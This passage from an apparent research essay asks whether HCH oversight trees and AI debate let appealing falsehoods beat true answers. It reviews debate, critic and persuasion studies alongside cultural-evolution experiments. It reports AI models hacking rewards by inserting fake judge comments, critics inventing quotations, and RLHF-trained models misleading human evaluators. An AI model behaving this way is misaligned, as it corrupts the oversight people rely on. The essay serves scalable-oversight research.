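Something similar seems plausible for memes, because a false story doesn't have to fit the facts and so can vary more. Suppose true messages have an average appeal of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and false ones an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. A true message beats a false one 71% of the time, so the second model predicts that true messages will win easily. But in a pool of ten messages, half of them true, the best true one averages 2.2 and the best false one 1.7. In a pool of a hundred they are about level, and in a pool of a billion the best true message is at about 7 and the best false one at about 9. The second model goes wrong because it assumes the same w at every level, whereas a parent near the root compares only messages that have survived the earlier rounds.

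Appeal has no natural unit, which makes it odd to ask whether its tail is heavy. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, avoid the difficulty by using ranks. Let Q(u) be the average quality of items at rank u, where 0 is the lowest score and 1 the highest. The expected quality of the best-scoring of N items is

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du.

As N grows, this depends more on the very top of the ranking. They prove that a larger pool can make the winner worse only if Q falls over some range of scores, so that higher-scoring items in that range are worse.

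They tested this on thirteen reward models and five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the answers in the top eighth of the scores were not worse than average. The other six combinations all involved writing computer programs. For three of those six models, taking the best-scoring of 32 programs was worse than taking one at random, by 8 to 17 percentage points. A reward model choosing among 32 answers is a fair stand-in for one parent with many helpers, but it is much less informative about the root of a tree with a billion nodes.

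Limiting the pool of candidates helps when the top-ranked answers are bad. On the six bad combinations, Gui and colleagues gained about 9 percentage points by capping the number of candidates, and almost exactly as much by choosing at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be picked. A parent could use either method, for example by reading a few randomly chosen answers instead of those its helpers recommended most strongly. But it would lose some of the benefit of selection on questions where appeal is a good guide.

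### Whether people allow for what they are not shown

A root with information about how messages reach it could correct for this. If its helpers tend to leave out evidence against design A, it would receive ten favourable answers whether or not A was good, so it could discount them. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) tested whether people make this kind of correction.

Participants in a laboratory at the University of Bonn had to estimate the average of six numbers that a computer had drawn from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one draw and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining draw on the same side of 100 as their guess. It added others at random only if there were fewer than three of these. Participants knew this rule, had to answer questions about it before starting, and earned more for accurate estimates.

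In one task, a participant typically saw 150, guessed high, and then saw 110, 150 and 110. Two draws were missing, so both had to be below 100, and such draws average 70. The best estimate is (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70)/6 = 110. Averaging only the four visible numbers gives 130. The median estimate among the 74 participants in this condition was 120. A control group of 38 got the same information, but with a 70 on the screen in place of each missing draw, and their median was 110.

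Enke measures neglect on a scale where 0 means a participant fully allows for the missing draws and 1 means they ignore them. The average over all eight tasks was about 0.5, but few people were consistently in the middle. About half of the participants followed a stable method, and 87% of those corrected either fully or not at all.

Many participants apparently never thought about the missing numbers. Arithmetic wasn't the main problem, since almost 80% knew the average of draws from the high or the low half when asked directly. People also ignored missing draws when the computer chose at random which ones to hide. Harder sums made neglect worse, even when it was no harder to work out what was missing. Simplifying the task lowered the neglect score by 0.2 to 0.3, but feedback on six earlier tasks didn't help. In an earlier version of the experiment, participants also saw the estimates of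 two other people who had received the same information, and they mostly stuck to their own.

This gives some reason to doubt that sharing its helpers' habits will lead every parent in HCH to allow for them. Enke's participants knew exactly how the computer selected what they saw and how many numbers were missing, yet many made no correction. A parent in a tree knows neither, and its question is harder than averaging six numbers. If H ignores what is missing, every node will too.

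A single sentence of advice reduced neglect. When the instructions and the screen told participants to pay attention to the draws they were not shown, median neglect fell from 0.50 to 0.10 and the average from 0.50 to 0.30. Designers could easily show such a sentence at every node. It would probably help less in a tree, where a parent who remembers that something is missing still has to find out what. The experiment shows how people read a selected sample, but it doesn't test whether catchy falsehoods crowd out true answers, because the computer hid numbers for disagreeing with a guess rather than for being dull.

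### What to measure in a real tree

Nobody has measured the quantities in these models for a real tree. Researchers could get most of them from the tree experiment with planted false answers. For unrequested warnings, they would need to record how many answers a parent reads, how often nodes invent warnings, and how often a parent passes on each kind of warning. They would also need to record whether a second copy of a warning changes the parent's mind, and which kinds of warning the checks miss.

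For rival answers, the main thing to measure is how often a false answer beats a true one. About 200 such pairs would usually be enough to tell a 60% win rate from 50%. Researchers should measure this rate separately near the bottom of the tree and near the root, since the answers that get that far may be of a different kind. They should also measure how often a parent spoils a true answer by rewriting it, which matters most for caveats.

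The relation between appeal and accuracy is harder to measure, because it matters among the most appealing messages, and there are few of those. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates the shape of the tail for each question from the scores alone, and selects more cautiously when many candidates score near the maximum. This method did better than fixed rules in the paper's tests, and it would suit a tree, where nobody knows the right answers. But a simple measure of how spread out the top scores were, which also ignores the right answers, failed to predict where Gui and colleagues would find harm. The accuracy of the top-ranked answers predicted it very well. So did the ordinary measure of how often a correct answer outscores an incorrect one, which is much easier to collect.

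Researchers would then have to extrapolate from a small tree to a large one, with little mathematical basis for doing so. Suppose the most appealing millionth of messages were all false. That would change the average accuracy of the most appealing of 1,000 messages by at most 0.1% of the possible range, but the most appealing of a billion would almost certainly be false.

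## Whether adversarial checking separates true answers from persuasive ones

A check keeps false messages from spreading only if it catches enough of every kind. In a tree of cooperative helpers, nobody has a particular reason to look for faults, whereas the debate scheme of Irving and colleagues rewards an opponent for finding them.

In the basic tree, the story of the town that went bankrupt over its trams reaches the root if each parent finds it worth repeating. Suppose a critic reads every answer before the parent does and is rewarded whenever the parent rejects one. The critic will look for weak points, and may discover that the town had also borrowed for a stadium. To keep spreading, the story must now be hard to refute as well as memorable. If true stories pass that test more often than false ones, a story's appeal starts to depend on its accuracy.

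Adversarial checking assumes that refuting a falsehood is easier than defending it. If a good speaker can make an unsound objection as convincing as a sound one, the critic only gives the parent a second persuasive message. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) expresses a similar condition mathematically. Two sides each choose from the moves available to them, and a judge must pick the side that deserves to win. If the deserving side usually has many more moves than the other, the judge can follow a rule that rarely errs. In the less favourable of two cases, where some information is private, the guaranteed limit on error shrinks only in proportion to this advantage. Experiments are needed to show whether the side defending the truth has more moves than the side defending a catchy falsehood.

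### Judges who cannot see the evidence

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known favourable result. Two copies of a language model read a science-fiction story, typically about 5,000 words long, and argued for different answers to a question about it. After three rounds, a judge who had not read the story chose between them. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked quotations that matched the text as verified. In a comparison called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question it.

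Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Language model judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time, respectively.

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model predicted the judge would like best. This is selection for appeal on a small scale. It made judges more accurate in debates, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more than the other side, but less accurate when a consultant argued without an opponent.

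In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael pointed out that the model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which made it unusually easy to exploit. His group repeated the comparison in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), using a better-calibrated judge and debaters that had been trained to win. Stronger debaters again made the judge more accurate.

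The verified quotations may explain much of the result, because a debater who misdescribes the story risks having the opponent quote the line that proves it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that Michael also found that many judging errors in consultancy arose because a human consultant obscured the relevant evidence. That closely resembles the missing caveat in the transit example. A critic who has read about all six tram projects has a strong reason to mention the sixth, so debate looks promising against omissions if the critic can see what the helper saw.

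### Judges who can see everything

In 2024 Zachary Kenton and others tested debate on mathematics, programming and logic problems that a weak judge could see in full. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) describe debate's gains over consultancy in these tests as smaller than in experiments where the judge could not see the story. They then investigated when a critic helps.

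In one test of adversarial checking, a model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The test used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers that a program can check. In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The judge accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected only slightly more right ones. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

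The pairings that succeeded were those in which the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims, for example by working through an input that was supposed to break the program. In the failures, judges did much less checking once a critic had spoken, and treated its opinion as evidence. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to separate the effects of these two conditions from that of the models' general ability. They also found that a single critique worked as well as a longer exchange.

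This is awkward for HCH, where the critic is a copy of the judge. The critic can know more than the judge only if it works longer than the judge can or asks helpers of its own.

Debate can also change the minds of people who start out wrong. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, researchers recruited 507 people and chose technologies that few of them would know about, such as supersonic aircraft. About half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%. When small groups voted after the debate, weighting each vote by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Guessing would score 50%, so a root relying on one such judge would still often be wrong, even after a debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment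 of Controversial Claims* (2025) had a similar result for claims about COVID-19, where debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9% and consultancy didn't help.

Results with models as judges conflict. In the COVID-19 study, models playing people with particular backgrounds reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. In the study of little-known technologies, debate helped some models but not others.

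That later study also had panels of copies of one model discuss the debate, which is close to what copies of H would do. In panels of three, a copy that was alone in holding the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a copy that was alone in holding the wrong answer abandoned it only 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, the pattern reversed, with 11.1% abandoning the right answer and 27.8% the wrong one. The researchers had told each judge what to believe, so copies given a false belief may have followed their instructions more firmly. But making copies reach a consensus lowered accuracy too, from 49% to 44%. Christiano's procedure for making rare failures rarer has three agents discuss a question before they vote, but these results suggest that copies should vote without discussing it.

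### Training for approval, with and without an opponent

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) seems to contradict Khan and colleagues. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on a reward that estimates how much people will approve of its answers. On both question answering and programming, this training made people worse at spotting the model's errors. The researchers also trained a model by rewarding only correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, this was because the training didn't reward the model for explaining its right answers convincingly.

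Both experiments rewarded persuasion, but only Khan's debaters had an opponent with a reason to point out their mistakes. The RLHF model also chose its own answer, whereas the debaters were assigned one right answer and one wrong one, so somebody always argued for the truth. Training can also teach a model tricks that would rarely appear in a few samples of its ordinary writing. The opponent was probably the main difference, because Khan's consultants, who had none, also misled judges more as they became more persuasive.

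The most direct comparison is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), in which a model was trained to solve competition mathematics problems and rewarded by a weaker judge model. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the model being trained also acted as a critic, writing a critique of at most 150 words and earning whatever share of the judge's votes the solver lost.

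Without the critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert fake comments from the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training it did this about 90% of the time. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. It then stayed near that peak, which matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy because nobody could tell when to stop training on questions without known answers. However, the version with the critic also used a quarter of the learning rate, which may partly explain why the judge stayed reliable for longer.

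In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think training for debate will probably teach a player to exploit the judge unless designers restrict what the players can do. With a weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solver and put its accusations in capitals. Letting the solver reply partly fixed the problem. In a separate test, a critic could learn to recognise wrong solutions, but learned only slowly how to convince the judge of the truth.

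Kenton and colleagues also describe work by Wells and others in which the critic learned to make spurious attacks while the solver's accuracy still improved. A designer who only wants a better solver might accept this, since the critic can be thrown away after training. But it is a problem in a tree that uses critics to decide which answers to pass upward, because a spurious attack on a true answer removes that answer.

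Mathematics is also a favourable test, because it is often possible to show that a step is wrong. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* starts from the worry that models will become persuasive faster than they become accurate on questions that are hard to verify. Its experiments imitate training by selecting the best of many attempts by each side, but they still use questions with known answers. Kenton and colleagues report that adding a critic improved accuracy in these experiments, but selecting for a better critic added little.

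### How easily people follow a persuasive message

An oversight tree would need fewer critics if people naturally resisted appealing falsehoods. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) collected 18,978 conversations, in most of which an AI system or a person tried to shift someone's view of a British policy. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. In another experiment, an AI system was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

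The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. When limited to human speed and human-length messages, it did no better than coached debaters. Across the groups in the first two studies, the average number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted most of the differences in persuasion (R² = 0.89), more than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75). People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false, with a correlation of 0.05.

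Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and the policy positions were not themselves true or false, so the study doesn't show that falsehoods beat truths. In the earlier model of two rival answers, equal persuasiveness corresponds to a win rate of 50%, at which false answers neither spread nor die out. The study also doesn't test debate, because no opponent answered the AI. It does suggest that nodes relying on their own impressions would often fail to notice false claims. The AI's effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but a node in a tree passes on its answer before the effect has time to fade.

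*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that arguments for true and false claims were equally persuasive when people were unsure of the answer. Models were less able to persuade people of a falsehood if those people were already confident of the truth. But people gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong. True claims also had a smaller advantage when models did the persuading than when people did. A node usually asks a helper because it is unsure, and true claims had no advantage when people were unsure.

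The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks people are much less gullible than this suggests. In his book *Not Born Yesterday* and an interview with 80,000 Hours, he argues that if listeners lost out on average by believing what they heard, they would have evolved to stop listening. Chimpanzees mostly ignore a person who points to help them find something, whereas humans rely on communication for almost everything. Mercier argues that humans could become this open to information only because they also became good at checking it, a combination he calls open vigilance.

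Mercier's experimental evidence comes from small logical and mathematical puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. People are often sure of the wrong answer, but change their minds quite easily when given a good argument for the right one. He thinks people more often reject something true than accept something false. People who refuse vaccines, for instance, have usually heard the correct account and dismissed it. He expects people to be stubborn when strangers bombard them with claims and they can't argue back, but mostly rational with colleagues, friends and family.

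That is encouraging for a tree in which nodes can question their helpers. It also fits the finding that critics help when the judge can check a definite counterexample. But a judgement about what a transit system will cost has no short proof, unlike the solution to a puzzle. The evolutionary argument shows only that listening must benefit listeners on average, so they could still make large errors on unfamiliar subjects.

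Mercier also observes that people with first-hand evidence that their employer is hiding something dangerous tend to keep quiet out of fear, while people who say that an all-powerful agency arranged a terrorist attack usually show no fear of it. So people sometimes spread claims that they don't act on. Nodes in a tree never have to act on what they pass upward, so they may check it less carefully than they would advice about their own lives. If Mercier is right that people mostly err by rejecting truths, a tree could also lose dull but true reports even if its nodes were hard to fool.

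### Flaws that neither side can find

Even a judge who cares only about evidence needs a critic who can find the flaw in an argument. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described arguments whose flaws are impossible to find in practice, a difficulty known as the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with prime numbers.

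Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob knows she is wrong, because a quick test can show that a number has factors without revealing them. Alice divides the possible factors, from 2 up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Nine of these ten claims are true. Bob must choose one to challenge, but no known method could find the factor in a reasonable time. If he can only guess, he has a one-in-ten chance of picking the right range, and then Alice divides that range into ten more. After five rounds, the chance that he has picked the right range every time is one in 100,000.

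A cost estimate can fail in the same way. Suppose a helper estimates the cost of a tramline by adding up 10,000 items, and the total is half what any similar line has cost. The critic can be fairly sure that something is wrong, but every item looks reasonable. If the rules require the critic to identify a faulty item, the estimate stands. The helper may have produced the estimate in good faith. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that obfuscation arose naturally in earlier experiments. Critics could make it more common in a tree by removing the falsehoods whose flaws are easy to find.

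Prover-estimator debate is their answer. It lets Bob express doubt without having to locate the flaw, and makes Alice find a mistake in his doubts instead. It runs as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a question yes or no. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward if a random draw from Bob's probability matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into subclaims.
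3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from these probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, and a fixed rule works out the answer they imply. Alice gains if this answer differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. Bob receives the opposite.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with the probability Bob gave it. The stakes rise by a fixed factor in each round.
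6. In the last round, the claim is small enough for a human to judge, and the human's verdict takes the place of the random draw.

Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither Alice nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice picks one, which is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does the same thing again, his estimate is off by at most about 0.01. She earns very little, even though Bob never found the flaw.

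The guarantee depends on a property called stability. A way of splitting a question into subclaims is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the question is whether most of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to change the answer, so ρ is 4. A chain of 100 steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 100, because if each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 100%.

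An honest Alice can expect to earn at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

over d rounds of splitting, whatever Bob does. For this, she must be able to answer every subclaim that arises, and her way of splitting the question must be stable. A dishonest Alice faces a different limit. For any strategy she adopts, there is a Bob, using moderately more computation than she does, who holds her average earnings to about this amount multiplied by how often her answers are right. Alice therefore has to be right nearly every time to earn the full amount. If no stable way of splitting the question exists, Alice may lose with a true answer, so the method gives up some usefulness for safety.

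Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a corrected version in July 2026, after three researchers who have since become coauthors found an error in the original definition of stability. The corrected theorem still assumes that training reaches the right equilibrium and that people judge the smallest claims correctly. It also has practical drawbacks. With ρ at 4 and ten rounds of splitting, the amount an honest Alice can count on is about one four-millionth of the stakes in the last round, which would be hard to detect in noisy training. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is ten.

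In principle, combining subclaims by a fixed rule gives strong protection against memes. A striking phrase can't influence how the subclaims are combined, so its appeal matters only when a human judges the last small claim. HCH relies on people to combine the answers, and would have to take away much of their freedom in how they do so to get the same protection.

### A critic at every node

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* states its guarantees in terms of how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. In a tree, the rate at which the check rejects true answers also matters.

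The earlier model of two rival answers shows why. Suppose false answers beat true ones 60% of the time, and a critic strikes out half of the false answers and a tenth of the true ones. If parents choose as before whenever both answers or neither survives, the false answers' win rate falls to 35% and they die out. If the critic also strikes out half of the true answers, the false answers still win 55% of the time and keep spreading. The two kinds of answer break even when the critic strikes out 40% of the true ones. A critic who objects to every unrequested warning would keep both false and true ones from reaching the root.

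So a critic at each node should help when it can see more than the parent and raises objections the parent can check. Those conditions are plausible when the objection is about a missing project or a bug in a program, but much less so when it is about which risks matter most.

Selection can also act on the critics. Suppose a parent receives five critiques and has time to read one. If it picks the most striking, objections compete for attention just as answers did, and the parent may reject a dull but true answer because of a catchy objection. The same happens if a parent keeps returning to the critic whose objections it found convincing. Training a critic to win has a similar effect, as the invented quotations showed. Designers could instead reward critics only for objections that a separate check confirms, and choose at random which critique a parent reads.

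In the debate experiments above, the verdict doesn't go to another judge, so none of them shows whether these effects build up over several levels. The tree experiment with planted false answers could test this if the tree had four levels below the root and three helpers per node. Each of the 81 nodes at the bottom would read one document from a large collection, and the root would answer a question whose correct answer the experimenters know. Some planted answers would have a flaw that one document reveals, while others would have a flaw that shows up only across dozens of documents, too many for any single critic to read.

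The experimenters would run the tree in four ways:

- with an extra ordinary helper at each parent, to match the labour of a critic
- with one critic at each parent
- with five critics at each parent, who reads only the critique that looks most convincing
- with one critic who earns money only for objections that the documents confirm

At every level, they would record how many false answers of each kind remained and how many true answers the critics had removed. If adversarial checking works, adding one critic should make appealing falsehoods rarer at every level, including the one just below the root, without a matching loss of true answers. If this happens only when the documents must confirm an objection, the confirmation matters more than the argument. If true answers disappear faster when parents choose the most convincing of five critiques, selection is acting on the critics too. If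 the falsehoods with scattered flaws remain in every version, ordinary critics are not enough, and designers would need something like prover-estimator debate.

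## Whether contact with experiment keeps answers true

Prover-estimator debate still leaves the last small claim to human judgement. An experiment could settle some of those claims regardless of anyone's opinion. In the exchange with Dai, another participant asked Wentworth about "Humans-in-a-science-lab consulting HCH", a tree whose members could run experiments on a significant proportion of the subquestions. The participant thought HCH is particularly vulnerable to memetic selection because its answers aren't frequently checked against empirical facts.

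In the transit question, the construction helper could have engineers drill test holes along the route of design A. The helper studying usefulness could run a bus there for a month and count the passengers. The story of the bankrupt town would then have to compete with a passenger count, which stays the same no matter how well someone tells the story. But these tests can't show how much risk of delay to accept for a better service.

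Wentworth answered by imagining a society of copies of himself. Without experiments, he thought, they would be fairly pessimistic about their chances and would spend a huge part of their effort finding other ways to stay grounded. He didn't consider this a deal-breaker, because background knowledge already supplies "far more bits of evidence than any experiment ever run" and the copies could still run experiments on each other. Even so, he would be "a lot more optimistic" if they had an experimental channel.

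He is surely right about the amount of background knowledge, but a new experiment has an advantage over remembered facts. A helper who knows how six tram projects turned out can think of an explanation that fits all six. If the helper has to predict next month's passenger count, everyone will be able to see if the prediction is wrong.

### Avoiding tests and shifting blame

Wentworth had already argued that a laboratory wouldn't remove the selection he feared, because nodes would reflexively avoid or bury tests they expected to prove them wrong. Suppose the construction helper has said that design A costs a fifth more to build, and suspects that the ground near the river is soft. It can order test holes somewhere else and truthfully report that it tested the ground. The attached experiment probably makes its answer more convincing to the nodes above it in the tree.

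Helpers also tend to shift the blame when a test does fail. Suppose the tree's prediction was that the trial bus would carry 8,000 passengers a day, and it carried 4,000. The prediction depended on answers about population, fares, the timetable and the weather, so the count shows only that at least one of them was wrong. Each helper can sincerely find a reason to suspect another's answer. If the helper who gave the wrong answer argues best, that answer survives even though the experiment disproved the prediction.

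He cites no evidence for how strong these reflexes would be, and both have partial remedies. A node that didn't write the answer could choose the test, and each helper could record in advance what result would count against its own part. If the prediction rests on ten answers, just one of them is wrong, and the laboratory can test them in groups, then testing half of the remaining answers each time finds the wrong one in at most four tests. Real predictions can rarely be divided so neatly, and testing with trial buses is slow. Laboratories would still be limited even with Dai's infinite free labour, so proposals for experiments would also have to compete for the parent's attention.

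### When people can see what works

Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues came close to testing whether measured performance can matter more than ease of transmission in determining which ideas spread, in *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (2022). Each of their 3,450 participants had to find the hidden order of six images by comparing two at a time. If a pair was in the wrong order, the two images swapped places. Participants scored higher if they made fewer comparisons.

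The experiment had 20 populations, each with 12 generations of 15 people. From the second generation on, participants chose up to three people from the previous generation to learn from. In half of the populations they could see those people's scores, and in the other half they couldn't. Each population in one half shared its first generation with a population in the other, so both halves began with the same ideas.

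Two sorting methods became common. Selection sort always makes the same 15 comparisons, which makes it easy to describe and learn. Gnome sort chooses each comparison based on the results so far and can need as few as five, but people found it harder to explain and copy. By the end, selection sort dominated nine of the ten populations where scores were hidden, while gnome sort dominated eight of the ten where scores were visible, although only 13% of the first generation had used it.

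Gnome sort, the better method, spread even though 65% of the people who learned from a high performer didn't become high performers themselves. It spread because so many people chose to learn from those who had succeeded. In the earlier model of two rival answers, this corresponds to a high rate of copying errors outweighed by an even stronger preference for the better answer.

This is encouraging for an HCH tree that can run experiments, but the study's conditions were favorable. The scores were free, immediate and accurate, and they measured what the participants wanted to know. The easier method also worked, so no false idea was spreading. A follow-up study found that people learned the complex methods mainly by watching demonstrations. Written descriptions helped less, and written answers are what HCH nodes exchange.

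Feedback helped in other experiments too. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution*, improvement over generations requires only that people selectively copy successful solutions. But they don't always do this. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, researchers put an algorithm into chains of people working on a planning task, because its bias differed from theirs. People's performance improved for a while, but the gains didn't last. People seemed to copy the algorithm's solutions less often than equally good human ones, so a solution's source still affected whether it spread.

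### Good wheels and bad theories

The tool study mentioned with the relay shows that feedback can improve a result without improving people's understanding of it. Researchers in Lille had people adjust four weights on a wheel to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Each chain had five people who worked one after another, with five attempts each, and everyone after the first saw the previous person's last two settings and their speeds. Across 14 chains, the average speed of the final attempt rose from 124 metres an hour for the first person to 146 for the fifth, out of a possible 154 or so. Scores on a test of how the wheel worked stayed at about 4.5 out of 10.

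In another 14 chains, each person also wrote down a theory for the next. These theories had no noticeable effect on the wheel's speed, contrary to the claim in the relay discussion that they could make the next person do worse, but they did change what people tried. The wheel's speed depends on how far the weights are from the axle and where the centre of mass lies. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, only six got one that covered both factors. Another 32 got a theory about one factor, and they mostly tried settings that fitted it, so they learned more about that factor and less about the other. The remaining 18 got irrelevant theories.

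The track therefore tested the settings but not the theories, so a bad theory could pass down the chain along with a good wheel. This matters for HCH because a parent often receives the theory. The root wants to know why design A attracts more passengers in order to judge whether the design still will in twenty years, and a successful trial doesn't establish the reason.

Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran a version of the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg and reached a less pessimistic conclusion about understanding. The wheels again got faster, but the participants' written theories, which the researchers graded, also improved over the first four generations. Better theories were associated with faster wheels. Scores on the Lille test were unrelated to theory quality or wheel speed. Högberg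 and colleagues argue that the test was flawed, because participants had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of them. If they are right, testing something can also improve people's explanations of it.

### Maize and wood ash

Traditional ways of making food safe show that people can find something true without being able to explain it. Levy (2022), in *Culturing Belief*, gives maize as one example. Peoples of the Americas cooked it with wood ash, lime or ground seashells, which releases niacin, a vitamin the body otherwise can't absorb. Asked why they added ash, they often said only "it is our custom". When maize spread to Italy, Spain and later the southern United States without this custom, many people who lived on it developed pellagra, a disease that can end in dementia and death. Doctors saw the connection with maize but suspected contamination, and researchers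 didn't identify the real cause, a dietary deficiency, until the 1910s.

Levy argues that individuals learn well from quick feedback, such as a nettle sting, and badly when an effect is slow and uncertain, as with smoking and cancer. A tradition can adapt to slow effects because it accumulates small improvements from many people over many generations. On this account, passing ideas along can work better than individual reasoning, as HCH's designers hope.

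But the custom survived because it helped the people who followed it. Levy contrasts this with memes, which can spread even when they harm their hosts, as a catchy tune can stay in the head of someone who hates it. In HCH, a node that passes a false claim about maize to its parent doesn't get pellagra, and a root that needs an answer this week can't wait several generations for this kind of selection to work.

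The explanations that go with successful customs resemble the wheel theories. In Fiji, taboos keep pregnant women from eating the more toxic seafood, which significantly lowers the risk of miscarriage. One explanation people give is that a child whose mother ate shark might have rough skin. Pregnancy outcomes tested the taboo without testing this explanation. An untested explanation may do no harm while conditions stay the same. But *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that adapting a technique to new conditions often requires knowing why it worked. People consult an oversight tree mostly about things that haven't happened before, so they would need to know the reasons too.

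### Experiments that select for the wrong thing

Scientists test their ideas constantly, but Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, argue that this doesn't suffice when careers depend on publishing. Their model has 100 laboratories, all of them honest. One new hypothesis in ten is true. A lab recognises a true hypothesis with probability W, which is 0.8, and mistakes a false one for true with probability

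α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e),

where e is the lab's effort, between 1 and 100. More effort means fewer mistakes but slower work, because a lab starts a study at each step with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e. Journals accept positive results about new hypotheses and never negative ones. After each step an old lab closes, and a new one copies the methods of a successful lab with small random changes.

The labs start with an effort of 75, which makes α 5%. By these formulas, about one in eight of their studies of new hypotheses has a positive result, and 36% of those results are false. A lab that makes the minimum effort has an α of 67%. It publishes almost nine times as much, and 88% of what it publishes is false. When Smaldino and McElreath ran the model, effort fell and false discoveries rose, even though no lab cheated or planned to publish more and every published claim had passed an experiment.

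Repeating experiments slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In one version, half of all studies were replications, and a lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned. Effort still eventually fell to its minimum, because the most successful labs were those that put in little effort and happened to avoid a failed replication.

Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model from its written description. They confirmed the main result but found a coding error that had stopped labs' inherited tendency to replicate from affecting their behavior. With the error fixed, replication grew to nearly all research before declining. A replication earned half as much credit as a new finding but was always publishable, so careless replications were at first the easiest way to succeed. Smaldino and McElreath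 (2023) published a correction and kept their conclusions. A tree that gave more weight to answers with more tests could fill up with easy tests in the same way.

Only part of this applies to the basic tree. Copies of H have no careers and don't inherit methods from successful copies, so their effort should stay constant. If they kept the effort at 75 and ran a second, independent test on every positive result, only about 3% of the hypotheses that passed both tests would be false. But the decline could return if parents kept returning to helpers who produced striking findings, or if designers trained the next model mainly on the transcripts that looked most successful.

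Journals' preference for positive results carries over more directly. A parent with little time may well keep the one test in ten that found something and drop the other nine. Some journals counter this preference with registered reports, in which they accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the result. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* cites evidence that these papers report negative results much more often than the rest of the literature. A parent could likewise decide, before the helpers run any tests, which ones they should report.

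Stewart and Plotkin (2021), in *The natural selection of good science*, reach a more hopeful conclusion from a similar model. They add theory, meaning the ability to choose hypotheses that are more likely to be true. Theory can restore high effort and reduce false positives to a technical minimum, even without replication. Labs do better when they have to choose between a stronger and a weaker set of hypotheses than when they get the stronger set without effort. Smaldino and McElreath's formulas suggest why giving labs good hypotheses wouldn't be enough. If half of all hypotheses were true instead of a tenth, the careless lab would still publish almost three times as much as the careful one.

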